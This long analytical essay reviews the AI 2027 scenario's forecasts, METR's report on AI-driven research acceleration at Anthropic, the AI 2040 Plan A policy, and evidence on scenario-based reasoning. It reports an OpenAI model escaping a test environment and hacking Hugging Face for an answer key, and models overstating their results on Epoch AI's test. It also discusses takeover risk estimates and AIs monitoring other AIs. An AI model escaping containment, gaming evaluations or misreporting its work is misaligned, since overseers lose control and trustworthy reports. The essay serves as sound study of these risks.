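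On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, which the scenario did not foresee. In the story, OpenBrain's leaders spend 2026 trying to go faster, and serious pressure to slow down comes only after the leak in October 2027. But the US government has so far been more relaxed than the story's White House is by the middle of 2027. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

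The story's job losses in 2026 fall mainly on junior programmers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found a similar but broader pattern, with employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI 19% below that of their peers. The cause is uncertain. In Canada, hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). The wider American economy looks fairly normal, as it does in the story. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026).

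### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project has changed its milestones as well as its dates, so its old and new forecasts are easy to compare wrongly. Since December 2025 it has mostly forecast the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would keep over its human software engineers, instead of the superhuman coder, which is a harder milestone. After the Automated Coder comes the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, comes later still and at least matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI when it compares its old and new dates.

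| Milestone | Forecaster | Median date (and when they made the forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Lifland | 2030 (April 2025) |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 (December 2025); mid-2028 (April 2026); November 2027 (August 2026) |
| Automated Coder | Lifland | Early 2032 (December 2025); mid-2030 (April 2026); January 2030 (August 2026) |
| Automated Coder | Halstead | January 2029 (August 2026) |
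| Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo | About the end of 2028 (August 2026); 2027 (November 2026) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland, Halstead and their other co-authors | 2027 (November 2026) |
| TED-AI | Kokotajlo | 2028 (April 2025); December 2030 (December 2025); about mid-2029 (April 2026) |
| TED-AI | Lifland | 2031 (April 2025); January 2035 (December 2025); about mid-2033 (April 2026) |

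Even within a row, the dates don't all mean quite the same thing. In August 2026 the group found that only some of its forecasters had been allowing for government intervention. It decided that all its dates from then on would assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland's interview with Filan came out that same month, but the forecasts he gives in it predate the August update.

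The December 2025 dates come from the AI Futures Model, which replaced the two methods used in April 2025. It tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. At first the forecasters used METR's time horizons to set the level of effective compute at which coding would be automated.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the dates forward by about a year and a half. Time horizons had kept growing fast with new models, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant 4 months per doubling, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months, so a good part of the shift came from his opinion of one model.

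By August the group had become unhappy with time horizons. Nobody knew which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Its favourite replacement was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. If U is the uplift today, A the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and D the doubling time, the wait is

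D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were U = 2, A = 20 and D = 5 months. The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 (U − 1) to 19 (A − 1). That takes 4.2 doublings of 5 months each, or about 21 months, which from August 2026 gives May 2028. The full model reaches the milestone sooner because growth speeds up as AI automates more of the work.

The answer depends heavily on present-day uplift, which METR struggled to measure. The same formula gives May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2, near the top of the range from METR's experiment, and September 2027 with the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported.

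A third method extrapolated AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo said he was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the group admitted that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if different people had built each method independently.

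### The reversal of November 2026

When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions in February, they guessed that it would still be hard at the end of 2026 to be very confident whether takeoff would begin in 2027. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. It gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the forecaster, and called for a pause.

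The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which had come out five days earlier. METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with staff. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Most earlier information about the pace of research inside AI companies had come from the companies themselves.

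METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one score and had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure.

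From these figures, Lifland and colleagues derived an AI-driven speedup of 1.7. A simple calculation gives almost the same answer, since 80% of the 0.9 increase over the normal rate is 0.72, and adding back the normal rate of 1 gives 1.72. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one, which would lead to very different conclusions.

| Rate of progress compared with the past | AI-driven speedup, if AI causes 80% of the acceleration |
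|---|---|
| 1.3 (low figure that wouldn't surprise METR) | 1.24 |
| 1.4 (with models from all developers included) | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 |
| 3 (high figure that wouldn't surprise METR) | 2.6 |

A speedup of 1.7 in overall progress means that the researchers themselves are working many times faster. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the report and hadn't seen the unredacted version, worked through the steps for a doubling in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Computing power also contributes to progress, so algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Better algorithms depend on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, researchers' labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner,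 the labour speedup needed by now may be around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about twelve times.

Lifland and colleagues concluded that reality was five months ahead of AI 2027. A rougher comparison gives a lead of at most two months. In the story, OpenBrain's progress multiplier reaches 3 in January 2027, which makes overall progress twice as fast as normal. Overall progress in the story must therefore pass 1.7 times the normal speed by that month, two months after the METR report. The five-month figure must come from a different conversion. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions. By either comparison, reality is no longer far behind the story on the measure where it had scored 17%.

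The speedup had surprised the forecasters too. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November. They considered several explanations for why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. For their new forecast, they compared six methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
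| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if there is a software-only singularity | 2027 |
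| The August model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its employees reported about themselves, so they are not fully independent. In the last method, over 96% of Kokotajlo's simulated futures had a smaller speedup than 1.7, so the February 2027 date comes from the few in which AI was already unusually far along. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the method gave later dates.

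### How much the METR report can support

METR said Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the published report, so outsiders can't check it. By Cotra's account, the redactions included the reasons for thinking that AI was causing most of the current acceleration. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and isn't paid to reach them, but it said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

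The public evidence is less dramatic. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the index, and fell to 1.4 when it included all developers' models. METR suggested that the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because Anthropic's models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That reading does not hold once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

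Progress can also accelerate without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR likewise thought that factors other than AI doing the research had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. AI 2027's scenario depends on AI itself causing the acceleration, since a single improvement in training methods wouldn't keep speeding up research.

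Anthropic's statements make a large effect more plausible. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress to double, plausibly because of AI. Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

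Mowshowitz wasn't surprised by the report and thought that people who were greatly revising their views should have done so months earlier. But in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was more alarmed and thought AIs might take over within six to twelve months.

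The best public evidence against such an early date is Epoch AI's experiment *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though they already knew about the human method and still didn't fully solve the problem.

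This doesn't contradict METR's estimate, because an AI can speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments while humans supply the ideas, which is roughly what Agent-3 does in the story. But a Superhuman AI Researcher must also come up with the ideas, and the models were far from doing that on Epoch AI's test. The evidence on research taste is mixed. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI's test covered only one invention and used publicly available models, so it can't rule out rapid progress inside the companies. But it is a reason to doubt forecasts that extend Anthropic's recent speedup in a straight line to full automation.

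## What changed when the group began recommending policy?

AI 2027's front page disclaimed any recommendation, but its authors already had a record of giving policy advice. In October 2024, while the team was still drafting the scenario, Kokotajlo and the policy writer Dean Ball published an article in *Time* on four ways to make AI companies more transparent. Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy. The group gave more advice soon after the launch. By mid-May 2025 the AI Futures Project had published "Make the Prompt Public", a post about people's right to know what an AI is doing, and in June it told readers what they could do about AI 2027.

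The disclaimer was true of the text of AI 2027, but the AI Futures Project later built a policy argument on the scenario. Its *AI 2040* (2026) begins by recalling that the group had predicted "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". In 2025, the group had described the scenario less firmly, as a best guess.

The group announced the change in advance. In December 2025 it ran a guest post, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, by Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the research centre Constellation who had been working with the group. Marsh told hostile readers to wait a couple of months for a "positive vision for AGI" that would give them better targets. That vision appeared seven months later.

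### Plan A

AI 2040: Plan A came out on 9 July 2026, after most of a year's work. Larsen led the project, with Dean, Lifland, Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Alexander wrote some of it, but less than he did for AI 2027, and he stayed off the list of authors partly so he could discuss it more freely.

In the scenario, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the candidates argue over five plans.

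| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races to superintelligence as fast as possible |
| C | Slows down by a few months, while staying ahead of China |
| B | Does the same, and also holds China back with export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| A | Makes a deal with China under which both develop AI slowly and in the open |
| S | Agrees with other countries to shut AI development down |

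The winner chooses Plan A, and the two countries make their deal in 2029. Companies would otherwise have built superintelligence in 2030, but the deal delays it until 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 2030 was Larsen's median date and that he himself expected superintelligence a bit sooner.

Neither government trusts the other, so each has to be able to check what the other is doing. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and the governments order them to sell only to licensed buyers, with inspectors from both sides watching. Most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and many of the rest can be traced through sales records. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach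 an intelligence explosion, which is one reason not to let the slowdown run much longer than that.

For about six months in 2029, nobody trains new models. Engineers refit the old data centres so that they can serve customers but are very inefficient for training, for example by limiting how fast the chips exchange data. All new training then takes place in new data centres, where companies must publish their methods and research, though customers' chatbot queries stay private.

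Kokotajlo pushed harder for this "total research transparency" than his co-authors, some of whom thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. He expects it to let dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so that no chief executive or president controls the only army of superhuman AIs. It would also make it harder for a company to give a popular chatbot a secret political agenda. He also argues that it would help safety research. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key. OpenAI released the details slowly, and Kokotajlo complained that outside scientists could already have been studying the incident if they had access to all of them.

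AI then improves at a controlled pace until the mid-2030s, when it reaches the level of top human experts and the countries pause again. They put these AIs to work on alignment in guarded data centres, with AIs from other companies watching them. If alignment proves harder than expected, the second pause can continue past 2040.

The plan includes an unusual safeguard in case the deal collapses. By then the world would have far more chips than in 2029, so a new race would be faster than the one the deal had prevented. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times faster, and a hundred times as much makes it about ten times faster. If going from fully automated research to superintelligence would have taken a year in 2029, it would take about five weeks with a hundred times the chips. Each country therefore builds its new data centres where the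 other can destroy them without killing many people. America's are in Mongolia and China's are in Canada, and some have kill switches that the rival controls. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction.

### Which parts are forecasts

Plan A describes itself as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but most of it is still a kind of forecast. The authors decided that the American government would make good choices. They aim to portray everyone else's behavior realistically, and they describe what they think would follow from the main recommendations.

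Under the plan, the economy grows by about 85% in a single year in the early 2030s, and countries agree to cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. A "citizen's dividend" supports the rest, rising from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035 after adjusting for steep falls in prices. Alexander therefore tells critics who would call this a plan against growth that even its slower world moves faster than the fast one they imagine.

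Other passages are harder to classify. In the story, foreigners get a smaller dividend than Americans. Kokotajlo would prefer equal payments, at least in the long run, but thinks a real government would be less generous. He told Luisa Rodriguez in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that he felt a bit bad about how difficult it was to tell recommendation from prediction. The team had noticed the problem before the launch and written a supplement about it, though it could have delayed publication and done more. It is surprising that the team let this ambiguity through after similar trouble with AI 2027's title. The *Washington Post* covered the launch under the headline "He warned AI could lead to extinction. Now he says there's a better path", but the article's web address still labelled Plan A a "prediction".

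The authors give their plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if that happens, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these figures give a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. He defends the plan as the least bad one he knows of, and his overall view is that "we are not going to solve these problems in time".

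### Would the two countries agree?

Most of the criticism was about politics. Axios' *First look* (2026) listed the obstacles as a gridlocked Congress, tension with China, and an administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety. Semafor's columnist thought Plan A read "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside greed and self-interest, but liked the optimism and wondered whether it might win more support for AI safety than fear had. Kokotajlo answered that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion. He told Axios it was still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

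Alexander argued that China would accept, because its leaders have their own reasons to fear a runaway technology and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie. But the United States has a motive to refuse, since it is ahead and would be sharing its research with a rival. Kokotajlo answers that America would keep its lead in computing power, and that China is probably getting the algorithms already because the companies' security is poor.

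Alexander also conceded that such deals tend not to last. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undid them, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A reviewer at the site Bayesian Investor saw hope that powerful AIs might eventually enforce the agreement themselves, but expected that ability to be weak when Plan A first needs it.

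Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, attacked the mechanism that is supposed to make the deal safe. He complained that it treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient land rather than sovereign countries. His more serious objection was that a data centre that is easy to destroy may tempt someone to destroy it. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side has weapons that would survive a first strike, so neither has to fire in a hurry. Under Plan A, a government that suspects the other of cheating might seize or destroy its rival's chips during a false alarm, before it loses its own. This is a good objection. The group argues that Plan A's worst case is a return to the chips of 2029, without the deaths of a nuclear exchange, but destroying most of the world's newest data centres could itself start a war.

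A reader, Csaba Tóth, raised a different political objection in response to the launch post, also called *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). He thought a government that really believed in superintelligence would take over the AI companies, and one that didn't would have no reason to make a deal with China. Plan A needs leaders who are alarmed enough to sign a treaty but still willing to leave the technology in private hands. If Tóth is right, leaders that alarmed would take over the companies, causing the concentration of power that the deal is meant to prevent.

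The group has tested Plan A in about ten of the roughly one hundred tabletop exercises it has run. These went much better on average than the ones based on AI 2027. In one that failed, the players limited computing power but didn't make research public. They learned little about alignment in several years, and then a new administration removed the limits. The exercises can show what might go wrong with a deal, but they start after the two countries have agreed to something like Plan A, so they can't show that anyone would make one.

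It is also unclear who the intended readers were. A commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum said politicians don't know or care about acausal trade, a speculative idea about bargaining between agents that never communicate. The team had moved its thoughts on how to divide the galaxies into an epilogue and a supplement to avoid putting off people in Washington. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the ending had alarmed many readers anyway, and that part of him wished they had left it out.

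AI 2040's reach is hard to compare with AI 2027's because there seems to be no count of visitors to the newer website. On the group's blog, the launch post had 200 likes and 53 comments, slightly fewer than the 209 and 62 on the forecast update the group wrote in a hurry that November. These numbers are too small to indicate much about the website's readers. The press took an interest, and the 80,000 Hours interview ran for nearly four hours.

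### Rules for American companies

Within weeks, Kokotajlo thought the scenario had things in the wrong order, because nothing important happens in it until the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, because China is more likely to take the offer seriously from a country that has already accepted some of the burdens. Domestic regulation would also be quicker, which matters because a breakthrough could come while diplomats were still talking.

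At the end of July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI research. The AI Futures Project responded with *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which it wrote in less than a week and labelled tentative.

| Option | What companies would have to do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving their best models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers | They could stockpile training data for later |
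| Minimum shares | Use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | It slows progress most at the earlier, less dangerous stages |
| Older AIs only | Do AI research only with models that are at least nine months old | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Stay below a level of risk that outside assessors estimate | Companies or officials could put pressure on the assessors |

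The second option leaves 5% for making AI more capable. A regulator can't easily tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable. The option's requirement to publish solves this problem, because a company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay the full cost and give its competitors the results.

The group thinks the fourth option would be the best if governments could run it well. Its example assumes that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of AI takeover, and that the rules could cut that chance to 40% while keeping America ahead of China. The group calculates that, with three leading companies, 40% works out to about 1% per company per month. This is right for 18 months if the risks are independent, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ is about 42%. But the rules are supposed to lengthen takeoff, and if it lasted 30 months, the same monthly limit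 would allow a 60% chance of takeover. The group acknowledges that even 1% is enormous compared with the American aircraft standard, which allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

The post responds to the fear of losing to China by arguing that Chinese companies depend heavily on American models and algorithms. It puts America's lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It also says that the government could impose a pause today with almost no preparation. That may be true technically, but the post later concedes that some of the measures could require Congress to act.

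The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, looked at the same question that August and was more cautious. Its *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* (2026) found real evidence that AI research was heading towards full automation but considered the resulting speedup and its dangers less well understood. It supported preparing, including by using America's existing AI talks with China to work on verification. Everyone at the AI Futures Project wanted to begin small trials at once and to start slowing AI seriously by the time it could automate coding. Some wanted a serious slowdown immediately, while others thought an immediate slowdown would do little or no good, partly because they expected automated coding later.

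On 30 September a member of the group testified to a Senate subcommittee. On 10 November Lifland and colleagues published a post forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They wrote that if the forecast was right, a pause or a substantial slowdown was "incredibly urgent", and that ideally the whole industry would stop and an international agreement would follow. The same day, the group proposed that companies disclose how they use their computing power. Eight days later it published a proposal for reallocating that computing power.

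### A stake in the dates

An organisation that wants a pause has a reason to prefer forecasts that make one look urgent. This could affect even honest forecasters, because they choose the inputs to their models and decide which new evidence deserves an update, and people who have spent a year planning how to avoid an early takeoff may be quicker to believe that one is coming. The November post is an obvious place to worry about this, because it moved the forecast dates earlier, drew a policy conclusion from them, and was published in a hurry.

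The motive is older than Plan A, though, since the authors and their donors were worried about AI risk before AI 2027 came out. Publishing recommendations made the group's interests easier to see. In 2025 a later median would have embarrassed the authors, but now it would probably also weaken their case for legislation.

However, the group has published later dates when its model gave them. It did so in December 2025, about halfway through its work on Plan A, and drew headlines about a retreat. A group picking dates for effect would probably not have done that. When it brought its dates forward again in April, it reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions. It also made the 2025 model's code public, which allowed Peter Johnson and titotal to find the errors in it.

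Outsiders can check code more easily than judgement, and the November forecast depends heavily on METR's redacted report about Anthropic. In that respect, readers are less able to check the dates behind the call for a pause than those in AI 2027, which made no policy recommendation.

Advocacy also makes the forecasts harder to test. The forecasters based their November dates on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows down. If the companies paused early in 2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher appeared, the forecasters could say the pause had worked, critics could say there had been nothing to stop, and neither could prove its claim. If nobody pauses, it will be clear by the end of 2027 whether the forecast was right, but that will be too late to help anyone decide whether to pause.

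A second opinion from people with no policy to promote would help sooner. The 2025 timelines supplement included one from FutureSearch, so readers could see how much the estimates depended on who made them. The overall forecasts in the November update came from the group's own members, who were also calling for the pause.

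## Are narrative scenarios a sound way to inform policy?

No government has ever dealt with AI that improves itself, so officials have no past case to study, and an invented one may be the best substitute. But a detailed story is unlikely to come true as written. If it has ten independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance that all of them happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. SE Gyges used this kind of reasoning to dismiss AI 2027. It is a good argument against expecting the exact plot, but an unlikely plot can still be worth studying.

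### Linked steps

Events in a real scenario are rarely independent. Several of them may depend on one underlying fact, such as how hard it is for AI to do AI research. Suppose there is a 75% chance that this is easy, in which case each step of the story is 95% likely, and a 25% chance that it is hard, in which case each step is 35% likely. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, since 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.8. But the chance that all ten happen is now

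0.75 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.25 × 0.35¹⁰

or about 45%, four times as high as before.

This works only if 80% is the chance of each step considered on its own. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote each period of AI 2027 assuming that the earlier periods had happened. Probabilities estimated this way already include the links between steps, so if each of ten steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all ten happening is about 11%, however closely they are connected.

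The links also affect how much an early success is worth as evidence.

| Chance that | Independent steps | Steps with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All ten steps happen | 11% | 45% |
| The last seven happen, once the first three have | 21% | 69% |

If the scenario's steps share a cause, three early hits make it about 98% likely that AI research is easy to automate, which raises the chance of every later step. If the steps are independent, the hits leave fewer steps to go but don't make the remaining ones more likely. The accuracy of AI 2027's early chapters therefore supports its later ones only to the extent that the same cause drives both. Company revenue is weaker evidence of this than a speedup of research inside AI companies, because revenue could have grown on schedule in many worlds where AI never learns to do research by itself. A research speedup is much closer to what the later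 chapters depend on.

An improbable story can also stand for a probable class of outcomes. The organisers of an office fire drill may announce a fire in the third-floor kitchen. Nobody expects that particular fire, but the drill is useful if fires in general are likely enough to prepare for and most call for the same response. Similarly, if people could lose control of AI in 40 separate ways, each with a 1% chance, the total would be 40%, and any one of them would be a reasonable example. If there were only four ways, the total would be 4%. The story would read the same in both cases, so its author needs another argument for how probable the whole class is.

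AI research could fail to take off in 2027 because of a recession, a chip shortage, a new law or a technical obstacle that takes six years to solve. None of these uneventful futures is especially likely, and most would make a poor story, but together they could easily be more probable than the takeoff.

### How detail affects judgement

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both events do. But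 the second group gave a probability more than three times as high as the first.

| Event in 1983 | Who estimated it | Event alone | Event with a cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet suspension of relations (cause: invasion of Poland) | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption (cause: price rise) | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people (cause: Californian earthquake) | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

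Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. The added cause makes the outcome easier to imagine, and people take this as a sign that the outcome is likely. No forecaster saw both versions, so none openly contradicted himself. Readers of a scenario also see only one version, the detailed one, and never have to estimate how likely the plain one is. In AI 2027, China's theft of Agent-2 makes it easier to believe that the American government would refuse to pause, even though a theft followed by a refusal is less likely than a refusal with or without a theft.

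*Burdensome Details*, an essay on LessWrong, applied the Istanbul result to futurists and worried about their "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories".

We can't conclude from the experiment that a story would triple a belief that starts at 30%, because Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to bring out the error and the forecasters were estimating events they thought very unlikely. The two psychologists also reduced the error by asking for counts instead of percentages. When students estimated the results of a survey of men's health, 65% made the error if asked for percentages and 25% if asked for numbers out of 100 men. Having them first estimate how many of the men were over 55 cut this to 11%. A reader of AI 2027 could try something similar by imagining 100 futures in which a company builds a superhuman coder, then estimating in how many of them China steals it,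 and in how many of those the theft affects an American decision to pause.

Writing more scenarios doesn't automatically help. Philip Tetlock, the forecasting researcher, had political experts imagine different ways Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to roughly 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%, according to economist Bryan Caplan's Econlib summary of Tetlock's book. The experts had also raised their estimates for things that didn't happen, so their forecasts got worse. Open-minded experts on the country did worst, while more dogmatic ones did better because they dismissed the strange possibilities.

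A table of probabilities that has to add up to 100% would have exposed this mistake at once. A simulation like the AI Futures Project's timelines model, whatever its flaws, could not have produced a total of 158%, because each run has only one outcome.

### Evidence that scenarios help

Some researchers have found that scenarios make people less overconfident. In a 1993 experiment by Schoemaker, business students gave wider ranges for figures such as a firm's market share after working with scenarios. He thought the method used one bias to counteract another, since vivid stories make unfamiliar outcomes seem more likely to people who had ruled them out too quickly. Alexander hoped AI 2027 would do this for readers who had never taken AGI seriously. But the same effect would push readers who were already worried further in the wrong direction.

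In a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology students became more confident in their 50-year forecasts after reading scenarios. Unlike Schoemaker's experiment, theirs had a control group. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, could find only one other experiment on how scenarios affect managers' judgement. In that experiment, scenario users were less swayed by the way a problem was worded, and they rated their own decisions as better. Its participants were students, as were Schoemaker's and Kuhn and Sniezek's.

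Phadnis and colleagues ran day-long workshops for American transport agencies. Participants included shipping executives, carriers and government planners. Each expert first judged whether the agency should make a series of real investments, such as roads, rail lines and ports, over the next 30 years. The expert then spent the morning studying one scenario through a brochure, a video and a group discussion. In the afternoon, everyone met to compare all the scenarios and look for investments that would be useful in most of them and wasteful in none.

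At one agency, experts changed 55% of their 343 judgements during the exercise, and those at a seaport changed nearly 70% of 285. But overall confidence hardly changed, with the port's average going from 0.811 to 0.814. People shifted towards investments that did well in the single scenario they saw in the morning, then preferred flexible investments once they had seen the whole set. The exercise had no control group because the agencies wanted to use everyone's advice, so some of the change may have come from a day of talking to other experts.

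The morning session is the closer comparison for AI 2027. Someone who reads one scenario about a race with China will probably favour policies that would help in such a race afterwards.

The largest test was a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In its first year, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to 45 minutes of training in scenarios, 45 minutes in probability, or no training (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). They scored the forecasts by squared error, from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Among people working alone, forecasts from the first week of a question scored 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Across the whole year, scenario training clearly improved accuracy compared with no training, and probability training improved it more.

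The scenario lesson taught people to imagine futures, but it also warned them against overpredicting change and against letting probabilities add up to more than 100%. Tetlock, one of the tournament's researchers, had seen experts make the second mistake. The result is therefore evidence for combining scenarios with some arithmetic, and probably not for using stories alone.

### Whether stories persuade

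A story may be the best way to get a busy official to think about a problem, even if it is a poor guide to probability. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 randomised comparisons with 24,380 participants in 12 countries. The stories were films, television, radio dramas and podcasts, mostly about health or prejudice. Compared with people who got no message or an unrelated one, the audience's beliefs moved 0.32 standard deviations in the story's direction, and its behaviour moved 0.21. A shift of 0.32 takes an average person to about the 62nd percentile of the comparison group. The effects were about as large when measured after a delay.

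Most of those comparisons tested a story against no message at all. In the 14 that compared a story to a non-narrative message that had the same content, Rahmani and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for the story. That is a small number of comparisons, and some earlier reviewers found that stories persuade better. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main benefit may be that more people, and different people, are willing to give a story their attention. The audience for AI 2027 fits this suggestion, since its five supplements made many of the same claims without a plot and far fewer people seem to have read them.

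The form of the story may also matter. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found a small effect for audio and video and no significant effect for print. This would favour the 80,000 Hours film over the original website, though a long interactive scenario is quite different from a health leaflet. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, another meta-analysis, found that statistics affected people's beliefs more, while stories affected their intentions more. If that carries over to AI policy, a story would be less effective than statistics at convincing someone that AGI is near, but it might be more effective at getting someone who already half believes it to act.

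None of these experiments tested whether the audience's beliefs became more accurate, and a well-made story about a false danger would presumably have worked just as well.

### Kahn and Shell

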